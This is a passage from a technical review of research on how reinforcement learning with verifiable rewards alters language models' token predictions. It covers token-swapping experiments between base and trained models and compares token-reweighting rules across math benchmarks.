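Even at these positions, the trained and base models had the same most likely token about 30% of the time, so training had changed that token's probability but not its rank. The trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three in more than 80% of cases under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. It had a probability below 0.01 in the base model in about 5% of cases under DAPO and almost none under SimpleRL.

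RLVR therefore mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible. The exceptions are tokens that rise from a probability below 0.01 to become the first choice. Fewer than 17% of positions under DAPO can have high divergence, so these promotions occur at less than about 0.85% of all positions. A response of 5,000 tokens could still contain as many as 40 of them. Meng and colleagues suspect that these promotions matter for reasoning, because they are more common in the stronger models.

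The log-probability difference puts more emphasis on low-probability tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that the tokens with the largest positive differences had lower probabilities than others, both before and after training. Their lower probabilities before training are partly a result of arithmetic, since a token at 0.9 can gain at most 0.105 in log-probability, while a token at 0.01 can gain up to 4.6. Their lower probabilities after training are more informative, because they show that many of the largest relative gains still leave a token less likely than others.

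Clipping affects how much training can reorder candidate tokens. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, using the usual upper clipping limit of 0.28 in one run and 0.2 in the other. With the tighter limit, fewer positions changed, but the largest changes were larger and average divergence at the start of responses was higher. The looser limit reordered the top few tokens more and promoted more tokens that had been very unlikely.

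This fits the way clipping works, because the limit applies separately to each batch and so slows the rise of a rare token's probability without stopping it. Real tokens gain probability much less regularly, but if one gained the maximum in every batch, it would take about 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5 with the limit at 0.2, and about 16 with the limit at 0.28.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes more

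To check whether fine-tuning a capable model always produces sparse changes, Meng and colleagues compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given texts token by token. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with SFT for five passes over 42,000 examples from a dataset of responses derived from DeepSeek-R1.

SFT changed the token distribution at more positions than DAPO did, and by larger amounts. Divergence was higher throughout the response, though it still peaked near the start. The fine-tuned model also promoted more tokens from outside the base model's top three, and more tokens that the base model had given a low probability.

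So fine-tuning doesn't have to be sparse. But the comparison doesn't isolate what makes RLVR sparse, because the two methods also used different training text. The SFT examples came from another model and would have contained many tokens that Qwen2.5-32B rarely generated. RLVR trains the model on its own responses, which consist mostly of tokens it was already likely to generate.

SFT may also have moved the model further overall. In a comparison with equal data and steps, SFT changed the weights of Qwen2.5-32B 2.4 times as much as RL did, and those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B 6.9 times as much. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses would better separate the effect of the reward from that of the text.

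### Uncertainty and change

If training acts mainly where the model is uncertain, entropy should predict which positions change. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) found that entropy predicted these positions almost perfectly. Verma had Qwen3-14B continue 32 mathematics prompts for 64 tokens each, always choosing the most probable token. Verma then scored the same 2,048 tokens with both the original model and a version trained for 200 steps.

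The rank correlation between a position's entropy and the size of its log-probability difference was 0.95, where 1 would mean that ranking positions by either measure gives the same order. The ordinary correlation was 0.63. The half of positions with the highest entropy accounted for 99.8% of the total change, and the top 5% accounted for half of it.

Meng and colleagues found a looser relationship between entropy and divergence. Low-divergence positions mostly had low entropy, as Verma's result would suggest. But under DAPO, the high-divergence positions included many where the base model had been confident, while under SimpleRL the changes were mainly at positions where it had been uncertain. Similarly, in the clipping comparison, training overturned a larger number of confident predictions with a limit of 0.28 than with 0.2.

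These findings are compatible because confident positions are common. Suppose training substantially changes 2% of a text's 800 confident positions and 40% of its 200 uncertain ones. An uncertain position is then 20 times as likely to change, but 16 of the 96 changes, or one in six, are still at confident positions.

A more serious problem is that the correlation may come partly from the way Verma measured change. Every scored token was the base model's first choice. If that token has probability $p$, then small changes $\Delta z$ in the logits change its log-probability by approximately

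$$\Delta\ln p\approx(1-p)\big(\Delta z_{\text{first}}-\overline{\Delta z}_{\text{others}}\big),$$

where the last term is the average change in the other tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1-p$ is small at exactly the positions where entropy is low. As $p$ goes from 0.6 to 0.9999, this factor falls from 0.4 to 0.0001, a ratio of 4,000. Unless the logit changes varied almost as much in the opposite direction, ranking positions by log-probability difference would come close to ranking them by uncertainty, whatever training had done.

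The JS divergence has a milder form of the same bias. In a choice between two tokens, raising one token's logit by 1 increases its probability from 0.5 to 0.73, which gives a divergence of 0.029. If the token starts at 0.01, the same change raises its probability to 0.027, and the divergence is only 0.002. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* also reports that ranking positions by the base model's confidence identifies the most-changed ones well, and this bias could contribute to that result too.

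The bias matters little for predicting what the model will write, because a small logit change at a confident position will rarely alter the next token. But low scores at these positions are misleading when the aim is to find where training changed the model.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a solution contains 100 digits, and training raises the chance of writing each one correctly from 0.99 to 0.999. The divergence at each digit is only 0.002, but the chance of getting all 100 right rises from 37% to 90%. (With top-p sampling at 0.7, neither the improvement nor the measured change would appear, because neither model could write a wrong digit.)

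The bias strengthens the evidence that DAPO can overturn confident predictions, because positions where the base model was confident need large logit changes to reach a high divergence. After the top-p cut, these positions show no divergence until the trained model gives the base model's top token a probability below 0.7. Divergence was also better than entropy at identifying the positions that affected accuracy in token-swapping experiments.

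Verma's result also covers only the first 64 tokens of each response, and the trained model's single-attempt accuracy was just 2.1 points above the original's on 30 problems. A better test would add random logit changes of equal typical size at every position and measure the resulting correlation. If it were close to 0.95, Verma's figure would be weak evidence about where RLVR acts.

### How changes build up during training

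To see whether token distributions changed gradually or all at once, Meng and colleagues used intermediate checkpoints from a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B to score responses from the final checkpoint, at step 200. Divergence from the base model rose throughout training, fastest at the positions that had changed most. The set of high-divergence positions gradually came to resemble the final set, then converged on it sharply near the end.

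In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took responses written by the base model, computed each token's log-probability at successive checkpoints and fitted a straight line to these values against the training step. The log-probabilities of tokens such as "wait" and "but" rose steadily, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell.

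The lines' $R^2$, the share of variation they explain, clustered around 0.8. It stayed above 0.7 across 13 settings, which included models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and three training algorithms. Tokens with larger changes tended to follow a straight line more closely. A line fitted to a pure random walk has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44, so 0.8 is less impressive than it looks, but it still suggests a persistent drift.

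Steady drift in the logits could explain part of the late concentration that Meng and colleagues saw. For small changes, the JS divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. For two tokens that start out equally likely, logit changes of 0.5, 1 and 2 give divergences of 0.008, 0.029 and 0.090. A position that drifts at a constant rate therefore looks almost unchanged for a long time and passes a threshold of 0.1 late in training. The overlap with the final set also has to reach 100% at the last checkpoint, where the set is compared with itself.

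Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the straight lines to noise in the reward. Under that noise, evidence about rare patterns mostly cancels out, while frequent patterns of success repeatedly push the model in the same direction. They formalize this in a theorem showing that, while the model stays close to its starting point, the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of the starting model's successful responses.

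The team ruled out several other causes. The parameters still changed almost linearly when they replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent, raised the learning rate tenfold, or skipped supervised training before RLVR. To test the noise explanation, they added noise to SFT, where weights normally follow a straight line less closely. The median $R^2$ of the weights rose from 0.43 to 0.58, then fell when the noise became too strong. This supports the explanation, but the increase closes less than half the gap to RLVR's values near 0.8, so noise may not be the only cause.

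A log-probability can't rise linearly forever, because it can't exceed zero. A token at probability 0.5 whose log-probability rose by 0.1 every 100 steps would reach certainty after about 700 steps. The researchers also tested the linear trend by extrapolating the logits beyond a checkpoint. The extrapolated model averaged 46.7% across four benchmarks, compared with 44.8% for the model that was actually trained. The direction of extrapolation was clearly useful, but the extrapolated model beat the one it was supposed to predict, so late training must have departed from the linear trend.

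### Choosing among ways to solve a problem

Small shifts at a few positions can change whole solutions if those positions determine which method the model uses. Chen, Li and Zou (2025) build a theory on this idea in *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs*. They used language models to sort responses into reasoning patterns and followed the patterns through training. Each pattern's success rate stayed fairly stable, while the model increasingly used the more successful patterns. Training mainly affected a sparse set of critical tokens.

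In their theory, the model first chooses a pattern $r$ and then answers correctly with a fixed probability $Q_r$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, the best possible trained model chooses patterns with probability

$$\pi(r)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(r)\,e^{Q_r/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier choice between approaches A and B, which succeed 50% and 10% of the time, $\beta=0.1$ raises the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.988. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best approach takes all the probability.

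The formula gives the optimal distribution but not how long training takes to reach it. To analyze training time, Chen, Li and Zou assume no penalty, exact average updates and an independent logit for each choice. They prove that the best pattern quickly becomes dominant if the model's overall success rate is already higher than that of every other pattern. The choice between A and B meets this condition, because the overall rate of 34% is above B's 10%.

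Training is much slower when a second-best pattern also beats the average. Suppose the model has three approaches.

| Approach | Probability | Success rate | Expected push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 90% | +0.021 |
| Second-best | 0.70 | 60% | +0.077 |
| Worst | 0.25 | 10% | −0.098 |

The overall success rate is 49%. The second-best approach receives almost four times the push of the best one because the model uses it much more often. With a step size of 1, the best approach loses a little probability at first, falling from 0.050 to 0.049. The overall success rate comes close to 60% only when the worst approach has nearly disappeared. The push on the second-best approach then fades, and the best one can overtake it. The theorem's estimate of this delay can grow faster than exponentially as the best approach's initial probability shrinks.

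In real training, the sampled responses may also miss the best approach, an obstacle that the exact updates leave out. If its probability is 0.05, there is a 66% chance that none of eight sampled responses uses it.

Chen, Li and Zou ran RLVR on long arithmetic problems, starting from models that had learned different mixtures of patterns through SFT. Some runs quickly settled on the best pattern, while others took a long time to reach it.

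The theory fits the finding that RLVR mostly reorders plausible tokens, since choosing a different method may require only a few such changes. But it assumes that training never makes the model better at carrying out a method, so it leaves out gains such as those from writing 100 digits more reliably. The stable success rates in *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* support that assumption only to the extent that the language models sorted the responses correctly, and the researchers say their categories need further validation.

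## Swapping tokens between the original and the trained model

The few positions where training changed the predictions most may explain the gain in accuracy, or many of the changes there may only affect style. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng and colleagues tested this by generating each response with both the original and trained models. One model wrote most of the text, and the other supplied tokens at positions where their predictions diverged.

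### The procedure

The experiment needs a primary model, an intervening model, a divergence threshold $\varepsilon$ and a budget of $k$ swaps. It generates a response as follows:

1. Give both models the prompt and the text so far, and compute the JS divergence between their next-token distributions.
2. If the divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$ and some of the budget remains, sample the next token from the intervening model. Otherwise, sample it from the primary model.
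3. Append the token and return to step 1, until the response ends or reaches the length limit of 8,000 tokens.

In forward swapping, the base model is the primary model and the trained model intervenes. Reverse swapping exchanges the roles. Once the budget runs out, the primary model finishes the response alone.

Some swaps have no effect because the intervening model picks the same token the primary model would have written. The table counts only swaps that changed the token, and shows how many were needed on AIME 2024 to raise Qwen2.5-32B to roughly the trained model's accuracy, or to bring the trained model back down.

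| Trained model | Direction | Threshold | Swaps per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Forward | 0.03 | 38 | 3.86% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reverse | 0.05 | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Forward | 0.08 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Reverse | 0.06 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

DAPO needed more swaps partly because its responses are longer. Dividing the number of swaps by the share of tokens swapped suggests that forward-swapped responses are about 1,000 tokens long for SimpleRL and 3,600 for DAPO.

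The pattern was similar on AIME 2025 and for Mistral-Small-24B. On AIME 2025, 13 forward swaps per response raised accuracy from 5.3% to above 14%, slightly higher than the SimpleRL model's 12.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so that lead amounts to less than half a problem.

### How much the design guarantees

Part of this result follows from the procedure. With a threshold of zero and an unlimited budget, the trained model would write every token at which the two distributions differ, so the mixture would be identical to the trained model. For a threshold on KL divergence, Meng and colleagues prove that

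$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{mix}}\,\|\,P_{\text{trained}})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0],$$

where $P_{\text{mix}}$ and $P_{\text{trained}}$ are distributions over whole responses and $N_0$ is the number of tokens that the base model writes. The proof adds up the divergence at each position, which is zero where the trained model writes the token and at most $\varepsilon$ elsewhere.

At realistic lengths, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything about accuracy. With a threshold of 0.03 and 950 tokens from the base model, it allows a divergence of up to 28.5. The mixture stays much closer to the trained model because the two models' predictions are nearly identical at most positions. In the experiment, the remaining differences below the threshold had little effect on accuracy, at least under top-p sampling at 0.7, which already hides some small improvements.

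In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) inserted the trained model's choice wherever it differed from the base model's, and matched the trained model's accuracy exactly in four pairs of models. This match was guaranteed because, when both models always choose their most probable token, the procedure reproduces the trained model's response word for word. Their control, which inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens, is more informative. It did no better than the base model alone, and often did worse.

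Meng and colleagues also tried replacing tokens at random positions, which improved accuracy only slowly. This is expected if the models differ at only a few positions, since replacing a random 8% of tokens corrects only about 8% of those differences.

A stricter control changes which tokens are inserted at the same positions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, inserting the trained model's top choice wherever it differed from the base model's. These insertions made up about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Every mixed response began with "Alright", and forcing only that first word raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. Also using the base model's own top choice wherever the two models later disagreed raised it only to 14.7%. Most of the gain after the first word therefore came from the trained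 model's particular tokens, and less from removing randomness at those positions.

### Choosing where to swap

Divergence is only one way to choose the positions. Huang, Meng and colleagues compared it with other rules in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*. In their version of forward swapping, the base model first draws a token, and a rule then determines whether the trained model draws a replacement. The rules replace a token if

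- its log-probability difference is below a negative threshold, meaning that training made it less likely;
- the KL divergence between the two models, averaged over both directions, is above a threshold;
- the base model's entropy is above a threshold; or
- a random number falls below a chosen rate.

The team tested three trained models on AIME 2024: the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), and UniReason, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. ORZ started from the same base model as DAPO but used an older algorithm with a critic. Replacing 5% to 30% of tokens was enough to roughly match the trained model's accuracy under every selection rule except random choice. The log-probability difference needed the fewest replacements, around 10%, followed by divergence and then entropy. For DAPO, replacing 8.8% of tokens under the log-probability rule gave 52.0% accuracy,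 compared with 52.6% for the trained model itself.

Entropy comes last because it can be high at positions that training left unchanged, such as those where the model chooses between synonyms. Divergence excludes those positions but doesn't depend on which token the base model has just sampled.

In the earlier example, training reverses the probabilities of two tokens, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. The divergence is the same whichever token the base model draws. But the log-probability difference is −0.41 for A and positive for B, so with a threshold of −0.3 the rule replaces A and keeps B.

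| Rule | Draws replaced | Draws that change | Final probabilities of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 100% | 52% | 0.40, 0.60 |
| Log-probability difference | 60% | 36% | 0.24, 0.76 |

The directional rule keeps the tokens that training favors. It also overshoots the trained model, choosing B 76% of the time instead of 60%. In general, if the rejected tokens have a combined probability of $r$ in the base model, each ends up with $r$ times its probability in the trained model. Part of the rule's efficiency may therefore come from changing the probabilities more than training did.

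Entropy can still help identify which positions to change. Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's top choice wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, so they needed the trained model only to supply the tokens, not to locate the positions. This matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another and improved on the base model in the other two, while affecting between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens.

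### Going beyond the trained model

If the log-probability difference points toward better reasoning, moving further in the same direction might improve accuracy without more training. Huang and colleagues tested this with a method they call extrapolation. With $p_v$ and $q_v$ again for the base and trained models' probabilities, the extrapolated probability is

$$\pi_{\text{extra}}(v)\propto q_v\left(\frac{q_v}{p_v}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

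The strength $\gamma$ was 0.05 or 0.1, so the change is small. In the example above, $\gamma=0.1$ raises the probability of B from 0.60 to 0.62. The method uses the adjusted probabilities only when the log-probability rule triggers a replacement, because most other differences are negligible and amplifying them could distort good predictions.

Huang and colleagues prove that some amount of extrapolation helps in an idealized setting where every complete response has its own logit. In this setting, each training step adds a multiple of a response's advantage to its logit, so the logits of responses with higher rewards always rise relative to those with lower rewards. Continuing in the same direction therefore raises the average reward, unless all rewards are equal. Real networks share parameters and learn from noisy samples, so the proof is a reason to try the method, but we can't use it to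 predict how well the method will work.

On AIME 2024, the team tried five thresholds for each model and two strengths at each threshold. The best of these ten settings exceeded the trained model's accuracy in all three cases, but choosing it on the test problems themselves favors the method. The averages over all ten settings are more cautious estimates.

| Model | Trained model | Replacement, average of 5 settings | Extrapolation, average of 10 settings | Best extrapolation |
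|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 52.6% | 52.0% | 53.9% | 55.4% |
| ORZ | 46.2% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
| UniReason | 54.6% | 53.5% | 54.3% | 55.8% |

On average, extrapolation beat ordinary replacement for every model, but it beat the trained model only for DAPO. When the DAPO model wrote the response itself, extrapolating at 5.2% of tokens also raised its accuracy, from 52.5% to 55.3%. Extrapolating at 20% of tokens did not raise it further.

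On Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, the smaller strength scored 0.2 to 0.8 points higher than replacement in all six comparisons. The larger strength helped DAPO and UniReason but lowered ORZ's accuracy by about a point. So the direction seems useful beyond contest mathematics, though the best strength depends on the model. The method also requires running two models at once.

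*RAST* (2025) uses a related idea, taking the changes that reinforcement learning made to a small model's predictions and applying them to a larger base model's predictions.

### How a few tokens redirect a response

In forward swapping, the base model writes more than 90% of the tokens, but it is continuing a text that includes tokens from the trained model. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The few inserted tokens changed how the base model approached the rest of the problem.

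Early swaps can influence the most text. Meng and colleagues found that the first few swaps already changed accuracy measurably in both directions. They always swap at the earliest positions above the threshold until the budget runs out, so a larger budget adds swaps later in the response. The resulting curve therefore can't show whether an early swap affects accuracy more than a late one.

Early position alone doesn't explain the gain, however. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, supplied tokens to the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base. When the larger model wrote the first quarter of the tokens, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 25.7%. When it wrote only about 4% of the tokens, at positions where the two models' predictions differed strongly, accuracy rose to 29.1%.

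The damage from reverse swaps is harder to explain, since most of the tokens they insert look reasonable. Many slight disadvantages may add up. If each swap in a model reduced the chance of success by the same proportion, the reduction per swap would be about 4% for SimpleRL, with 29 reverse swaps, and about 1% for DAPO, with 173. A reader would be unlikely to notice such small disadvantages in individual tokens.

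Accuracy fell gradually as the number of swaps increased, but this doesn't show that every swap contributed. Average accuracy would also fall gradually if only a few swaps were decisive and they occurred at different places in different responses. Distinguishing these explanations would require making one swap at a time and sampling many continuations after each.

Tokens that mean nearly the same to a reader can also have very different effects on what a model writes next. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied this in Olmo-3-7B, whose training included many synthetic examples of reasoning. "Okay" opened 83% of those examples. Starting a response with a period, two line breaks and "Okay" made the model reason at length, while starting with "Answer" led to a short answer.

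The researchers then replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data and retrained the model from an intermediate checkpoint. With "Chicken" in the opening, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited data. A model can therefore learn to treat a token as a sign of what kind of text should follow, whatever the word means. Similarly, inserting a base model's token into a trained model's solution could lead the trained model to write a less careful kind of solution.

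A token's effect also depends on where it is inserted. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' study, the trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per response, often before checking its work. When a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait" in place of section headings that came after formulas, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Many of those headings marked ordinary transitions, so writing "Wait" there could disrupt reasoning that was going well.

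On a small number of problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they replaced a few of the base model's tokens with the trained model's, then recovered when they replaced more. Some of the inserted tokens were unfamiliar to the base model, which failed to continue coherently until the trained model supplied more of the text.

### Whether the base model could find the gain alone

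Meng and colleagues conclude that training steers the model toward lines of reasoning already accessible to the base model. The swaps support a weaker conclusion, that the base model can complete better solutions when the trained model chooses some of the tokens. The trained model runs at every step, identifies where to swap and supplies the replacement tokens, which can reflect abilities that the base model lacks.

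Successful swapping does not prove that the base model already had the ability. In Shen and colleagues' results, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters went from 0.4% to 32.5% accuracy on AIME 2024 when an 8-billion-parameter model supplied about 13% of the tokens. The small model's own reasoning version scored only 9.2%. If the swap proved existing ability, the small base model would have to possess much of the ability of a model 13 times its size.

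Replacing a small percentage of tokens can also help a lot. Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined 38 correct mixed responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The responses contained 9,099 replacements that changed the text, or about 240 each. Three quarters were ordinary changes of wording, but 202 were numbers, about five per response, and correcting a single number can determine the answer.

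Two models can also agree on most tokens and still produce different responses. *RAST* reports that a 32-billion-parameter base model chooses the same token as the trained model about 95% of the time when it follows the trained model's response. In a response of 1,000 tokens, it would choose differently in about 50 places, and without the trained model nothing would return it to the original path.

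The better test is to improve the base model without using the trained one. Wang, Dravid and colleagues did this by searching for a good two-token opening. They took 20 openings that the base model considered likely and used each one to sample 16 answers to each of 30 problems. They then chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most, without using the correct answers. On MATH-500, the chosen opening raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for its RLVR-trained version. It raised Qwen3-14B's from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

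Openings explain less of the gain in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment on AIME. Starting the response with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. That figure is uncertain, because "Alright, I", the trained model's usual opening, gave only 11.6% accuracy, about half the improvement from "Alright" alone. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried power sampling, which favors whole responses that have high probability under the base model. It did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME over choosing the most probable token at each step, so the base model's probabilities were not enough to identify the later choices that mattered.

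With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. Because the mixture used both models at every step, its additional solutions do not show what either model could have found alone.

A base model may be able to learn the later choices from its own responses if a checker marks which responses are correct. Akgül and colleagues trained base models on a few hundred of their own right and wrong responses, adjusting only high-entropy positions and sampling no new responses during training. The resulting models were at least as accurate as RLVR-trained ones. The training did not use an RLVR-trained model, but it did use the checker's verdicts, which the base model does not have when it answers a new problem.

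## What reweighting experiments say about the explanations

If an explanation of RLVR correctly identifies the tokens that matter, giving those tokens more weight in training should raise accuracy, and giving them less should lower it. Researchers have tried several rules for reweighting tokens, and accuracy has improved even under rules that directly contradict each other.

### Less weight for rare tokens

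Yang and colleagues, who argued that rare tokens dominate GRPO's updates, tested two remedies. The simpler one multiplies the advantage of each sampled token by

$$w=\alpha p+(1-\alpha),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\alpha=0.3$, their setting for logic puzzles, a certain token keeps its full weight and a very unlikely one gets a weight of about 0.7.

The other remedy, Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti), trains in two stages. The first uses only sampled tokens with a probability of 0.5 or less, and the second uses the rest. The first stage also changes the probabilities of the high-probability tokens. If a high-probability token in a good response becomes less likely during the first stage, its gradient grows, so the second stage raises its probability more strongly. Reversing the order lowered accuracy below that of plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth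 of five passes through the data.

On knights-and-knaves puzzles, reweighting improved on GRPO's accuracy by 35.9% in relative terms for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. With REINFORCE++, a similar algorithm that normalizes advantages over the whole batch, reweighting raised the same model's accuracy from 23% to 34%, and the combination raised it to 41%.

The REINFORCE++ result came from setting $\alpha=0.1$, so the weights ranged only from 0.9 to 1. An 11-point gain from such a small change is surprising. With GRPO, the best values of $\alpha$ were between 0.2 and 0.3, and values outside that range could do worse than no reweighting. Yang and colleagues used the same random seed for every run, so their results don't show how much of these differences is due to chance.

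The gains on mathematics were much smaller. With Qwen2.5-7B and two training sets, reweighting raised the average score by 1.0 and 1.3 points, and Lopti raised it by 0.6 and 0.8. Combining the two methods did not improve the score further. On the first training set, reweighting's whole gain came from one of the six measures, the share of AIME problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. That share rose by the equivalent of two problems, while the average of the other five measures fell from 41.0% to 40.9%.

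### More weight for rare tokens

In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, Huang and colleagues did the opposite. They had found that the tokens whose log-probability rose most over a training run tended to be improbable ones, so they gave improbable tokens more weight:

$$w=1+\alpha(1-p)$$

Yang and colleagues' weight can be rewritten as $1-\alpha(1-p)$, so the two rules are the same formula with opposite signs. The table applies both to the earlier example, in which sampling a token with probability 0.02 pushes the logits 9.8 times as much as sampling one with probability 0.90.

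| Rule | Weight at 0.90 | Weight at 0.02 | Rare push relative to common push |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 1 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Less for rare tokens, puzzles ($\alpha=0.3$) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Less for rare tokens, mathematics ($\alpha=0.1$) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 8.9 |
| More for rare tokens, Qwen3-8B-Base ($\alpha=0.1$) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 10.7 |
| More for rare tokens, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ($\alpha=0.2$) | 1.02 | 1.20 | 11.5 |

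All these changes are mild. If the dominance of rare tokens seriously hindered learning mathematics, reducing the ratio from 9.8 to 8.9 would hardly fix the problem.

Huang and colleagues added their rule to DAPO and tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Average accuracy rose from 42.1% to 43.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 44.3% to 46.8% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The share of problems solved within 16 attempts also rose, from 57.9% to 62.3% for the first model and from 69.2% to 72.5% for the second. On Minerva's undergraduate science problems, accuracy rose by 3.3 points for the first and 1.5 points for the second. The team repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B training with the rule four times and reached at least the reported level each time.

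The same team also tried the rule that gives rare tokens less weight. It too beat DAPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaging 43.1%, although the share of problems solved within 16 attempts fell to 53.6%. Training with this rule was unstable at DAPO's usual upper clipping limit of 0.28, so the team lowered the limit to 0.24, which means the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

### Sampling rare tokens and learning from them

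Huang and colleagues also found more direct evidence that rare tokens are useful. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO but used top-p sampling to keep the least likely tokens out of the training responses. Even a mild cutoff of 0.95 lowered accuracy substantially, and stricter ones lowered it further. Sampling rare tokens in training therefore helped even though the tests, which used a cutoff of 0.7, excluded most of them.

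This result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues. If the model never samples an unlikely token, training can't reinforce it, even if it leads to correct answers. Reweighting keeps the token in the response and changes only how strongly the model learns from it. A closer test would sample all tokens as usual and then discard the gradients of the rare ones.

Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, ran such a test with a measure that separates two kinds of rare token. Their Relative Surprisal Index (RSI) compares the sampled token's probability $p$ with the entropy $H$ at its position:

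$$\text{RSI}=1+\frac{\ln p}{H}$$

The index is zero when a token is as surprising as the average token at its position. It approaches 1 for near-certain tokens and is very negative for tokens that are far more surprising than average. In the three-token example, the entropy is 0.375, and the tokens at 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 have indices of 0.72, −5.7 and −9.4. At a position with an entropy of 2, a token at 0.02 would have an index of −0.96, because low-probability tokens are common there.

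The training method discards tokens with an index below −6 or above an upper bound that depends on the model, so it discards the token at 0.02 in the first case and keeps it in the second. Lv and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and tested them on six sets of contest problems.

| Model | GRPO | Less weight for rare tokens | RSI selection, best of three upper bounds | RSI selection, average of three upper bounds |
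|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.2% | 11.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| 3B | 18.5% | 18.3% | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| 7B | 29.1% | 28.9% | 31.2% | 30.2% |

RSI selection scored higher than GRPO at every bound, but choosing the best bound from the test results exaggerates the gain. For the 7B model, a bound of 0.9 did worse than both 0.8 and 0.95, which suggests noise. The rule that gives rare tokens less weight scored slightly below GRPO at all three model sizes.

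The lower bound seems useful. Without it, the 3B model's accuracy fell from 21.8% to 18.5%, the same as GRPO's. Discarding tokens outside a fixed probability range, such as 0.1 to 0.9, also hurt all three models, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. So rare tokens may be worth learning from when the model is uncertain and mostly add noise when it is confident. But the lower bound would also discard a rare arithmetic slip. If the correct digit has probability 0.99 and the model writes the wrong one, the index is about −81, although He and colleagues' calculation implies that such an error can deserve much blame.

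The effect of the upper bound is harder to believe. In a choice between two tokens, the 3B model's bound of 0.9 drops only tokens with a probability above about 0.9999, whose gradients are almost zero. Yet restoring them lowered the score by 2.7 points. This may be because the method divides each response's total by the number of tokens it keeps, so dropping near-certain tokens gives the remaining tokens more weight, by an amount that varies between responses. The difference could also be due to chance, because each result comes from a single training run.

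### The most and least changed tokens

*Sparse but Critical* has the clearest example of opposite rules that both help. After finding that a few strongly changed positions account for RLVR's accuracy gain, Meng and colleagues tried to direct training toward such positions. They weighted each token by

$$w=1+0.3\Big(\sigma(\alpha D)-\tfrac12\Big),\qquad D=\rho-\ln\rho-1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from DelTA's scores and $\rho$ is the token's importance ratio. $D$ estimates how far the model's predictions have moved since it wrote the response. A positive $\alpha$ favors the tokens that have moved most, with weights from 1 to 1.15. A negative $\alpha$ favors those that have moved least, with weights from 0.85 to 1.

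The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each rule. The table shows these results beside those of Huang and colleagues, who used the same model and DAPO recipe.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Average | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO (Huang and colleagues) | 35.7 | 17.6 | 73.0 | 42.12 | 1 |
| Less weight for rare tokens | 36.4 | 13.0 | 80.0 | 43.11 | 1 |
| More weight for rare tokens | 39.1 | 18.5 | 73.6 | 43.75 | 1 |
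| DAPO (Meng and colleagues) | 33.6 | 18.8 | 75.1 | 42.48 | 3 |
| Favor the least changed tokens | 35.9 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 44.92 | 3 |
| Favor the most changed tokens | 36.7 | 20.0 | 78.4 | 45.05 | 3 |

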